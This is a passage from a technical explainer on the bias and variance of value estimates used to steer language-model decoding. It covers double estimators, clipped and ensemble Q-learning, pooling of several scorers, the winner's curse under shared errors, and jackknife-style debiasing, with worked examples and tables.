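None of these experiments isolates the upward bias of the log-sum-exp. The best-of-K experiments on text score complete responses, so they involve no soft value estimates. Exponential reweighting uses a log-sum-exp only to normalize the probabilities. The robot critics learned from the movements the model made next, without a maximum or a log-sum-exp over alternatives. ARGS and particle filtering take their scores directly from a reward model.

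Selection among noisy scores explains the mathematics results best. The scorer there is informative enough for larger K to help, and flattening early differences between its scores often helps further, as expected if those differences were partly noise. Such selection also explains part of the gap between proxy and true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, in the range where both rewards are still rising.

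The robot results and the Pythia runs in which any steering did harm suggest that the proxy was systematically wrong, since random errors can't make selection worse than chance. The ARGS result is harder to classify because choosing at random among the ten most likely tokens would produce worse text than the unsteered model. Random errors alone could therefore lower the quality if the steering were strong enough.

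A direct test of the log-sum-exp would increase N while holding K, $\beta$ and the reward model fixed. It would compare a program that values each token by the log-sum-exp of its rollouts' scores with one that uses their average. If the upward bias matters, the log-sum-exp program should increasingly favor tokens whose continuations the reward model scores erratically as N grows, and its true reward should fall below what the same method achieves with exact scores.

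## How do double estimators correct the bias, and what do they leave?

A double estimator uses one set of scores to decide which options to favor and an independent set to value them. If the first set overrates an option by chance, the second is no more likely than usual to overrate it, so noise no longer inflates the reported value. However, the resulting estimate is too low on average. The method also doesn't correct errors that both sets share. Valuing options more accurately doesn't by itself change which tokens a steered model favors.

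### One estimate to choose, another to value

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to value it. The double Q-learning algorithm that van Hasselt published in 2010 keeps two tables of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. After each action, the program picks one table at random to update. Updating $Q_1$ takes three steps:

1. Find the action $a^*$ that $Q_1$ rates highest in the new situation $s'$.
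2. Look up that action's value in the other table, $Q_2(s',a^*)$.
3. Move $Q_1(s,a)$ toward $r+\gamma Q_2(s',a^*)$.

To update $Q_2$, the program swaps the roles of the tables. Each experience trains only one table, so the errors in the two tables come from different data.

This removes the upward bias if both tables are right on average and their errors are independent. Once $Q_1$ has picked $a^*$, the error of $Q_2$ for that action still averages zero, so the expected value of $Q_2(s',a^*)$ is the true value of $a^*$. That value can't exceed the true maximum, so the double estimate is at or below the maximum on average. It is strictly below on average if $Q_1$ sometimes picks a worse action.

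Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, and every score has an independent error of $\pm1$, with either sign equally likely. The better option scores higher in the first set of scores three times in four. A single estimator reports the highest score in that set, which averages 1.25. A double estimator takes the option with the highest score in the first set and reports its score from a second set, which averages 0.75. The true maximum is 1, so the single estimator is 0.25 too high on average and the double estimator is 0.25 too low. If both options were worth the same, neither choice could be wrong and the double estimator would be unbiased.

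Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on a simulated roulette table with 170 possible bets. Nearly all of them lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, and the player can also walk away, which yields $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. These overestimates are so similar that they hardly affect the choice between bets, but they make every bet look better than walking away. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster, without significant underestimation.

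### A double estimator for soft values

A steered model spreads its probability over several tokens and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. The soft version below is derived from van Hasselt's idea, not taken from a published method.

Let $Q_1(a)$ and $Q_2(a)$ be two estimates of the true soft value $V_a$ after token $a$, with independent errors that average zero. The first set determines the steered probabilities,

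$$p_1(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_1(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b}\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)\,e^{Q_1(b)/\beta}},$$

and the second set values them:

$$D=\sum_a p_1(a)\,Q_2(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If we hold $Q_1$ fixed, $p_1$ and the KL penalty are also fixed, and each $Q_2(a)$ has expected value $V_a$. The expected value of $D$ is therefore $\sum_a p_1(a)V_a-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the value achieved by steering with $Q_1$. No policy achieves more than $V^*$, so the expected value of $D$ is at most $V^*$.

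The formula can also be written as a correction to the single estimator. The log-sum-exp of the first set equals $\sum_a p_1(a)Q_1(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so

$$D=\hat V_1+\sum_a p_1(a)\big(Q_2(a)-Q_1(a)\big),$$

where $\hat V_1$ is the single estimate. The second term is the average disagreement between the two sets on the tokens that the first set favors. For small independent errors it averages $-2B$, where $B$ is again the upward bias of the single estimator. The correction therefore turns a bias of $+B$ into one of $-B$.

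In the two-token example at $\beta=1$, steering with one set of noisy scores achieves $-0.164$ on average, so the double estimate averages $-0.164$ too, compared with $+0.217$ for the single estimate. These are the biases at other temperatures:

| $\beta$ | Single estimator | Double estimator | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.050 | −0.049 | 0.000 |
| 1 | +0.217 | −0.164 | +0.026 |
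| 0.2 | +0.431 | −0.069 | +0.181 |
| towards 0 | +0.500 | 0.000 | +0.250 |

Averaging the two estimates nearly removes the bias when errors are small compared with $\beta$, but not when they are large. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan et al., 2020) describes an earlier method for ordinary Q-learning, weighted double Q-learning, that also mixes the two estimates to reduce bias.

The derivation assumes that the scores in the second set are right on average. Soft values estimated from a few rollouts are too low on average, even with exact rewards, because of finite sampling. In the earlier example with very many equally likely tokens and one exact-reward rollout for each, the single estimator gives the correct value, 0.620. The double estimator gives 0.389, because the second set averages 0.5 and the penalty subtracts another 0.111. A double estimator corrects the upward bias from score errors,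 so it makes an estimate worse when the only error comes from sampling too few rollouts.

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) points out that most analyses of these methods consider the bias of a single update. Over many tokens, underestimation can accumulate just as overestimation does. If training passes double estimates back from each token to the one before it and makes new errors each time, every uncertain choice lowers the estimate further.

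### When the two estimates share errors

Suppose the errors in the two sets have correlation $\rho$. When the first set overrates a token, the second now tends to overrate it too, by $\rho$ times as much if the errors have equal variance and are normal or $\pm1$. For small errors the bias of the double estimator becomes

$$(2\rho-1)B.$$

The upward bias returns once the correlation $\rho$ exceeds one half, and at $\rho=1$ the double estimator is identical to the single estimator. In the two-token example at $\beta=1$, the bias is $0.381\rho-0.164$, which is positive when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.43.

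Correlation is a practical problem in Double DQN, the best-known version of double Q-learning for neural networks. Deep Q-networks (DQN) already keep an older copy of the network, called the target network, to stop the training targets from shifting at every update. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, use this copy as the second estimator. The current network, with weights $\theta$, picks the action, and the older weights $\theta^-$ value it:

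$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a}Q(s',a;\theta);\theta^-\big).$$

Double DQN requires no network beyond those DQN already uses. On Atari games, DQN's final value estimates were consistently higher than the returns its policy earned, while Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its own policy's returns. In two games where DQN's overestimates were extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began, while Double DQN learned much more stably.

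But a network and its recent copy make many of the same mistakes. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They instead trained two value functions, with each one valuing the actions the other picked, and varied how much of the network the two shared:

| Design | What the two estimates share | Bias | Typical score compared with Double DQN |
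|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | One is an older copy of the other | Up in 56 of 57 games | – |
| Two output heads | All hidden layers | Usually up, but less | 31% higher |
| Two longer branches | The early image-processing layers | Often down | 32% higher |
| Two networks | Only the stored experience | Often down, lowest overall | 23% higher |

The two-head design reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games. In a test on 11 games, giving each value function its own store of experience reduced the estimates further. In the most independent design, which used two separate networks, this also substantially lowered the game scores. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that shared layers help the network learn useful features, and that each value function may struggle to generalize from half the data.

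Among methods for language models, Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) is closest to the two-head design, because its twin value heads use features from the same model. The Atari results suggest that such heads remove only part of the upward bias, although the share they remove could differ for text.

Two sets of rollouts are a weaker safeguard than they seem if one reward model scores both. Suppose the program values each token by the plain average of its rollouts. Let the reward model's average error on a token's continuations have a standard deviation of 0.1 across tokens, and let individual scores scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 4 rollouts in each set, the correlation between the two sets' errors is

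$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.5^2/4}=0.14.$$

With 100 rollouts it is 0.80. More rollouts reduce the independent scatter but leave the shared mistakes. The total error shrinks, but splitting the rollouts can detect a smaller share of what remains.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

Clipped double Q-learning uses the smaller of two value estimates as the training target. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced it for systems in which one network, the actor, picks actions and separate networks, the critics, estimate their value. The paper reports that the Double DQN approach overestimated about as much as the ordinary method in this setting. The two critics in clipped double Q-learning are "not entirely independent", because they learn from the same stored experience and help to set each other's targets.

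The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. For two independent normal estimates with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the average distance is $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ and the minimum is too low by $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or about $0.56\sigma$, on average. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, this downward bias shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$. At $\rho=0.8$ it is only $0.25\sigma$, and if the two critics make identical errors, taking the minimum corrects nothing.

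For some problems this push is too strong. *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022) describes the resulting underestimation as large and reduces it by restricting the choice to a limited number of candidate actions. Maxmin Q-learning, the method of Lan and colleagues, adjusts the number of estimates instead. It keeps $m$ estimates for each action, takes the lowest, and then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. If all $K$ actions are equally good and the errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the formula that Lan and colleagues prove gives these biases in units of $\tau$, before discounting:

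| Estimates per action | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 | +0.96 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| 6 | −0.58 | −0.25 | +0.04 |

The right number of estimates depends on how many options are plausible. In a language model, that can range from one continuation at one token to dozens at the next. A fixed number of estimates would make the values too low at some positions and too high at others.

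The best number of estimates can also change during training. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which it rises from three to four as the errors grow, and keeping the number fixed makes the bias change sign. The paper's method compares the value estimates with the returns the current policy earns, and adjusts the number to bring the difference close to zero. The same check would work for text, but if the returns came from a faulty reward model, the comparison would miss that model's errors.

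In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ), Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) train ten critics and compute each target from the lower estimate of two critics picked at random. They prove that, for independent errors, the expected bias depends on how many critics the minimum is taken over, not on the total number. Adding critics therefore makes the ensemble's average less noisy without making it more pessimistic.

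On four simulated robots, REDQ's estimates were slightly too low, by nearly the same amount everywhere. An ensemble that used plain averages and a two-critic method updated as often as REDQ had less uniform errors, and both learned more slowly. Chen and colleagues argue that uniformity matters as much as the average bias, because equal errors don't change which action has the highest estimate.

REDQ's target also resembles the soft double estimator. It takes an action from the current policy, estimates its value with the critics and subtracts a temperature times the log of the action's probability. On average, this is a value minus a penalty that involves no reference model. But the policy learns from the average of the same critics that value its actions, so the weights it gives to actions are not independent of their estimated values. All ten critics also learn from one shared target, so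 an error in that target reaches all of them.

A more recent method replaces the minimum with the ensemble's average plus a learned multiple of the critics' disagreement. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method outperformed REDQ on most of 14 control tasks. The learned multiple became negative (pessimistic) for the training targets but stayed neutral or slightly optimistic for choosing actions. However, disagreement doesn't measure mistakes that all the critics make.

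A lower bias doesn't always produce a better policy. Lan and colleagues built a small problem in which the learner can stop with a reward of 0 or enter a state with eight noisy actions. When the noisy rewards were positive on average, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, and double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When the average was negative, double Q-learning was fastest. Overestimation makes a learner try uncertain actions, which helps if those actions are good. A program that steers with frozen values doesn't learn from the actions it tries, so it doesn't get this benefit.

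### A better value is not a better choice

The soft double estimator gives a different value estimate from the single one, but both use $p_1$ to steer the model, so switching between them at a single token does not change the generated text. When two sets of scores are available, averaging them improves the text more than keeping them separate.

The two-token example at $\beta=1$ shows the difference. The optimum is 0, and all four programs have the same two sets of independent scores:

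| Use of the two sets | Reported value | Achieved value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the second set | +0.217 | −0.164 |
| Steer with the first, value with the second | −0.164 | −0.164 |
| Average them, then steer and value with the average | +0.114 | −0.096 |
| Take the lower score for each token | −0.337 | −0.123 |

Only the double estimator's value matches, on average, what the program will achieve. Choosing by the average of the two scores achieves more, because averaging halves the variance of the errors, but the reported value is still too high. An independent third set could provide an unbiased estimate of the averaged policy's value. Choosing by the lower score makes the reported value much too low, but achieves more than ignoring the second set.

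Taking the lower of two estimates can also change what the model writes, because it penalizes tokens with noisy scores. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely and equally good, their estimation errors have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, and $\beta=0.1$. Taking the minimum lowers A's value by 0.17 and B's by 0.06 on average, and a difference of that size makes B about three times as likely as A. This protects against tokens that seem good only because their scores are noisy, but it also steers the model away from good tokens whose values are hard to estimate.

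A double estimate affects the text when the program uses it for an earlier choice. Suppose one branch ends immediately with a known value of 0, and the other leads to the two-token example. A single estimator gives the second branch an average value of +0.217, which favors entering it. The double estimator gives it an average of −0.164, which favors ending immediately. The branch's true soft value is 0, so −0.164 is too low as an estimate of $V^*$. But the program will use noisy scores inside the branch and achieve −0.164, so the double estimate is the right number for deciding whether to enter.

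Double Q-learning improves play by feeding corrected values back into the estimates that determine earlier actions. Soft Q-learning and the version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that copies values from later tokens could benefit in the same way. Best-of-K chooses only once, among complete responses, so a double estimator would only make the winner's reported score more accurate.

### Pooling several scorers

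To change the choice itself, a program can combine several scorers before it steers. Averaging helps only as far as the scorers make different mistakes. If $m$ equally accurate scorers have errors with pairwise correlation $\eta$, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{m}{1+\eta(m-1)}$$

independent ones. Ten scorers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent scorers, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

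The same expression appears in a 2026 analysis of a method called SLOP, short for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give each scorer $s_i$ a weight $\omega_i$ and choose responses with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\,s_i(y)\Big).$$

SLOP steers and scores with the same weighted combination of scorers, so it is not a double estimator, but it does change which responses it favors. A scorer can be a reward model or a language model's log-probability for the response. The reference model is one of the scorers, so SLOP can also adjust how closely the output follows that model. It learns the weights from a small set of prompts with known correct answers, extending HedgeTune, which calibrates a single strength setting.

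One experiment paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward that picked the wrong answer at a chosen rate. The model answered 63.4% of multiple-choice science questions correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always took its most likely answer. Following the reward alone is only as accurate as the reward. Combining the model and the reward, with weights learned from 200 questions, was about as accurate as the better of the two, and often more accurate than either. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly the rate of random guessing, its learned weight was negative, so the reward's preference for an answer counted as evidence against it.

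The second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. One model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions, and all four scored them by their average log-probability per token. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of candidates:

| Model that writes | One sample | Strongest best-of-K baseline | Equal weights | Calibrated weights, top score |
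|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Calibration added one to three points over the strongest baseline when a weaker model wrote the solutions, and nothing when the strongest model did. Much of the gain seems to come from having a strong scorer rather than from canceling independent errors. When Gemma wrote the solutions, calibration gave Phi a weight of 33.9, and the next largest weight was 10.2. When Qwen2 wrote them, those weights were 35.0 and 1.9. Pooling with equal weights did worse than the strongest baseline in all four cases, so having more scorers was not enough.

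Pooling without calibration can also fail completely, as it did with Kim and colleagues' ten robot critics, which must have overestimated the value of many of the same failing movements.

### Errors that survive a split

Two models trained on separate data can still make the same mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that the bias can survive when one model chooses a policy and an independently trained model evaluates it. Splitting the data removes errors due to random noise, but not errors that any model of the same kind would make.

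Applied to the soft double estimator, their argument adds one term. Let $b_a$ be the average error of the second set of scores for token $a$. With $Q_1$ held fixed, the double estimate exceeds the value the program achieves by

$$\sum_a p_1(a)\,b_a.$$

This term is zero if the second set's estimates are correct on average for every token. If both sets have the same systematic errors, steering gives more probability to tokens with a high $b_a$, and the second set's estimate is then too high as well.

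Bastani and colleagues give an example with a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at the full dose. An analyst has unlimited data on randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin, which has a slope of 0.995. Using this line, the analyst would choose the full dose and expect a benefit of 0.995, but the true benefit is 0. The line's mean squared error over all doses is only 0.0033, because it is badly wrong only in a narrow range. If the analyst splits the data and fits a line to each half, both lines predict the same benefit of 0.995 at the full dose.

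The true relationship in that example isn't a straight line, so the model is misspecified. In a second example, the model could represent the true relationship, but the data contain two features that almost always occur together, and only one of them matters. Regularization, which keeps coefficients small to prevent overfitting, divides the credit between the two. Predictions stay accurate on typical data, but the model predicts a benefit that doesn't exist for a policy that separates the features. With enough data, models fit to separate samples divide the credit in nearly the same way, so they make nearly the same mistake.

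A reward model could make this mistake with length. If thorough answers in its training data are nearly always long, it may give length some of the weight that should go to thoroughness. A second reward model trained on the other half of the comparisons would probably do the same. If steering then led to long, empty answers, both models would score them highly.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations, with employment chances set so that no policy could beat random assignment. Evaluation with prediction models still produced estimated gains of around 60%, close to some published estimates for the real problem. The estimated gains were also substantial when the policy was checked against models fitted to resampled data. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation, and only four of those 53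 trained the evaluating model on separate data.

The reliable alternative is to use real outcomes instead of a second model's predictions. That is hard for refugees, because nobody can observe how the same person would have done elsewhere. It is easier for language models, because the steered model can generate responses for people or an exact checker to judge. If only old responses from the reference model have trustworthy judgments, multiplying each true reward by $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ gives an unbiased average for the steered model $\pi$, but the estimate becomes noisy when steering is strong. In the three-token example at $\beta=0.2$, steering raises the probability of token C from 0.05 to 0.70, so each stored response with C gets a weight of about 14, and only one response in twenty contains it.

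## What does the correction cost in variance?

With the same number of scores, a double estimator usually has higher variance than a single estimator that averages them all. In the two-token example, its mean squared error is at least a quarter higher no matter how the scores are split. Splitting becomes worthwhile when many options are nearly equal, or when overestimates do much more harm than underestimates.

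### Two scores per token

Take the two-token example at $\beta=1$, with two independent scores for each token, each off by $+1$ or $-1$. A pooled estimator averages each token's two scores and puts the averages into the log-sum-exp. There are six possible outcomes:

| Average scores of the two tokens | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1/4 | 0.620 |
| 1 and −1 | 1/8 | 0.434 |
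| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 and −1 | 1/4 | −0.380 |
| −1 and −1 | 1/16 | −1 |

The true value is 0, so the average of the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is the bias, $+0.114$. The average of their squares, weighted the same way, is the mean squared error, 0.281.

A one-way double estimator uses one of each token's two scores to steer and the other to value the result. Half the time, the two steering scores are equal, so the estimator keeps the reference probabilities and reports the plain average of the valuing scores, which has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.5. Otherwise, it gives the token with the higher steering score a probability of 0.881 and subtracts a penalty of 0.328. The estimate is then 0.672, 0.434, −1.089 or −1.328 with equal chance. Its mean is −0.328 and its mean square is 0.897. Averaged over both cases, the bias is −0.164 and the mean squared error is 0.699.

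| Use of the scores | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimator, one score per token | +0.217 | 0.547 | 0.594 |
| Single estimator, both scores pooled | +0.114 | 0.268 | 0.281 |
| Double estimator, one way | −0.164 | 0.672 | 0.699 |
| Double estimator, roles swapped and results averaged | −0.164 | 0.408 | 0.435 |
| Double estimator, averaged over all four splits | −0.164 | 0.334 | 0.361 |

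The last row also allows one token's scores to swap roles without the other's swapping. Even this version has a higher error than pooling. The one-way version is worse than discarding half the scores.

When errors are small, the steered probabilities are nearly optimal, so mistakes in the steering scores hardly change the double estimate. Its variance is higher than the pooled estimate's because almost all of it comes from the valuing scores, which are only half of the total. Swapping the roles and averaging the results removes most of the extra variance when errors are small compared with $\beta$. At $\beta=5$, the mean squared errors are 0.252 for pooling, 0.263 for swapping and 0.515 for the one-way version.

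Averaging two scores also reduces the upward bias, without any split. For small errors, it halves the variance and so cuts the bias from $+B$ to $+B/2$, whereas the double estimator has a bias of $-B$.

Weng, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, found a similar pattern in the long run. When double Q-learning uses twice the learning rate of ordinary Q-learning, each of its two estimates has at least as large an error as the ordinary estimate, and their average has the same error. The proof assumes a single best policy and follows learning until the choice of action has settled, so it doesn't cover cases where options compete closely, which is where the upward bias is most persistent.

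### When splitting wins

More options favor the double estimator, because the bias of the pooled maximum grows with their number. Suppose $K$ options are equally good, each has two scores with independent normal errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the program picks the highest. These are the mean squared errors in units of $\sigma^2$:

| Options | Pooled | Double, one way | Double, swapped and averaged |
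|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.64 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The swapped version beats pooling with four or more options, and the one-way version with six or more. At most positions in a text only a few tokens are plausible, which favors pooling. Splitting gives the better value estimate when a program chooses among 50 candidate blocks.

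The double estimator does best when all options have the same true value, and worse when the true values differ by about as much as the noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) similarly recommends the double estimator when action values are very similar, and notes that overestimation can even be helpful when they differ a lot.

The better estimator also depends on how heavily overestimates are weighted relative to underestimates. In the two-token example, the swapped double estimator beats pooling if squared overestimates count more than about 3.3 times as much as squared underestimates. The one-way version doesn't beat pooling at any weighting, because its extra scatter produces large overestimates as well as large underestimates.

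### Mixing the two estimators

Since the single estimator errs upward and the double estimator downward, some weighted average of them is unbiased. Zhang, Pan and Kochenderfer, in *Weighted Double Q-learning*, choose the weight from the data. Let $a^*$ be the option that the first set of scores rates highest and $a_L$ the one it rates lowest. The single estimate then gets the weight

$$w=\frac{|Q_2(a^*)-Q_2(a_L)|}{c+|Q_2(a^*)-Q_2(a_L)|},$$

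and the double estimate gets the rest. If the second set also sees a large gap between the two options, the values probably do differ, and the mixture moves toward the single estimator.

The difficulty is the constant $c$. With 128 options, the biases were:

| True values | Single estimator | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | +2.66 | −0.06 |
| Evenly spaced up to 1 | +2.19 | −0.33 |
| One worth 1, the rest 0 | +1.62 | −0.86 |

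The best $c$ was infinite when all values were equal and about 10 when one option was clearly better than the rest. On van Hasselt's roulette problem, where the true value of a bet is about −$0.05, the method's estimates were $12.87 with $c=1$, $2.93 with $c=10$ and −$0.11 with $c=100$. A formula for $c$ reduced the average error to between 0.10 and 0.20 in all three groups above, but it uses the gap between the best and second-best true values, which is unknown during decoding.

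The table also overstates the benefit of splitting. According to the paper, both halves of the data share one random error per option, which a split could not remove. But the reported biases match a different set-up, in which each half has its own error, as large as the single estimator's. In that set-up, the single estimator gets no benefit from averaging.

Peer, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning*, change the split instead. Their method, EBQL, keeps several sets of estimates, picks the best action with one set and values it with the average of all the others. This amounts to a double estimator that uses fewer samples to choose than to value. With $N$ samples per option, $N_1$ of them for choosing, the mean squared error is

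$$\sum_a P(a\text{ chosen})\left[\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N-N_1}+(\mu_{\max}-\mu_a)^2\right],$$

where $\mu_a$ is the true mean of option $a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance of one sample. More samples for choosing make a costly mistake less likely, but leave fewer for measuring the winner's value.

For two options with normal errors and more than ten samples each, Peer and colleagues prove that the best $N_1$, the number of samples used for choosing, is always less than half the samples. It falls to a single sample when the options are nearly equal, because the choice hardly matters, or when they are far apart, because the choice is easy. Between these extremes, the best share reached about 0.4 in their example.

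That proof compares splits only with one another. With two options of equal variance, the pooled maximum has a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2/N$ whatever the gap, while every split has at least $\sigma^2/(N-N_1)$, so pooling has lower error than any split. Splitting can help when there are many options. For ten equally good ones, the mean squared error is $2.71\sigma^2/N$ with pooling, $2\sigma^2/N$ with an equal split, and $1.25\sigma^2/N$ with an ensemble of five sets. On a set of Atari games, EBQL outperformed both DQN and Double DQN.

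The right mixture can also differ between situations in the same task. In the two-sided test problem of Döring and colleagues, ordinary Q-learning can overvalue one side while double Q-learning undervalues the other. Their method, ADDQ, sets the mixture separately for each action. It learns a distribution of returns, as Q♯ does, and gives more weight to the double estimator for actions whose distributions have high variance relative to those of other actions in the same situation.

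In the test problem with normal rewards, the sample variance is right on average, but its relative standard deviation after $N$ trials is $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$, which is 50% after nine trials. A further problem with language models is that a wide distribution of rewards need not mean a bad estimate. A text with a 50% chance of success has the most variable reward, even if the network predicts that 50% exactly. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this problem by using the latest policy's observed returns to adjust the correction.

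### Removing the bias of a logarithm

When the scores are exact and the only problem is too few rollouts, other corrections apply. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, compares the estimate from all $N$ rollouts with the estimates that leave one out:

$$\hat V_{\text{JK}}=N\hat V_N-\frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_{N-1}^{(-i)}.$$

The leading part of the bias has the form $c/N$. Multiplying it by $N$, and the corresponding $c/(N-1)$ by $N-1$, gives $c$ both times, and the subtraction cancels the two. The remaining bias shrinks as $1/N^2$. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) notes that repeating the procedure removes further terms. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) attributes the use of the jackknife on log averages to Sebastian Nowozin and points out that it increases variance and does not guarantee that the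 estimate stays on the low side.

When continuations have a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the estimate from four rollouts at $\beta=1$ averages 0.591. The jackknife raises this average to 0.622, close to the true value of 0.620.

A harder prompt makes the price visible. Suppose the reference model succeeds once in twenty attempts, $\beta=0.2$, and the program draws 24 rollouts:

| Correct rollouts | Probability | Plain estimate | Jackknife |
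|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.517 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.593 | 0.627 |

The true soft value is 0.425. The jackknife reduces the bias from −0.094 to about +0.002, but raises the mean squared error from 0.059 to 0.076. It can't improve the estimate when no rollout succeeds, so it offsets the error in those cases by overestimating in the others. It even gives a higher value for one success than for two.

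The jackknife also does not correct errors in the scores. In the earlier example with both kinds of error, it raises the average two-rollout estimate from 0.760 to 1.020, further above the true value of 0.620.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses the jackknife in a setting that suits it well. The goal is to sample each response $y$ from a language model with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is its original probability and $\alpha=4$. This is equivalent to steering with the log-probability as the reward and $\beta=1/(\alpha-1)=1/3$. The reward can be computed exactly from the model, so there is no score error. At each decision, the program considers eight candidate tokens, draws eight rollouts after each, and applies the jackknife to the resulting token probabilities. Replacing the jackknife with the plain estimate lowered performance by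 4.29% on average across three models and three benchmarks.

Another method removes the bias completely. The soft value equals the average one-rollout estimate plus the average change from each further rollout, summed over infinitely many rollouts. *SUMO* (2020) applies this idea to log probabilities using Russian roulette. The program stops at a random point and divides each change it has computed by the probability $p_k$ of getting that far. This gives more weight to changes that are rarely computed, so the estimate is correct on average.

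The variance can be infinite. When a program adds rollouts one at a time, the squared change in the estimate from the $k$th rollout averages about $1/k^2$, up to a constant factor. If the program reaches the $k$th rollout with probability $p_k$, finite variance requires $\sum_k 1/(k^2p_k)$ to be finite, and a finite expected number of rollouts requires $\sum_k p_k$ to be finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least $(\sum_k 1/k)^2$, which is infinite, so no stopping rule can keep both the variance and the expected number of rollouts finite. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) also warns that stopping early leads to high and possibly infinite variance.

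*Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020) describes another way to remove the bias completely. A common version compares the estimate from a batch with the average of the estimates from its two halves. Most of the random error cancels, so the mean square of the difference falls with the inverse square of the batch size. Both the variance and the expected amount of computation are finite if large batches are rare enough, but not too rare.

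### Why a fixed number of samples can't be unbiased

All these unbiased methods sometimes need very many samples. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, explain why a fixed number is not enough. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$, and $X$ of its $N$ responses give that answer. Any estimator assigns some number $c_k$ to each possible count, so its average is

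$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}c_k\binom Nk p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

This is a polynomial in $p$ for any estimator, but $\log p$ is not, so no choice of $c_k$ makes the estimator unbiased for every $p$. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimate of the soft value for right-or-wrong rewards, $\beta\log(1-p+pe^{1/\beta})$.

Mohri and colleagues study training methods that reward an answer by the log of its frequency among perhaps 16 responses. The usual estimate is too low by about $\beta(1-p)/(2Np)$, which is largest for rare answers, so training discourages the model from exploring them. Answers that appear less often also contribute less to each training update, so the paper measures the bias multiplied by $p$. It proves that the worst case of this product can't shrink faster than $1/N^2$. (The paper writes $K$ for the number of responses.)

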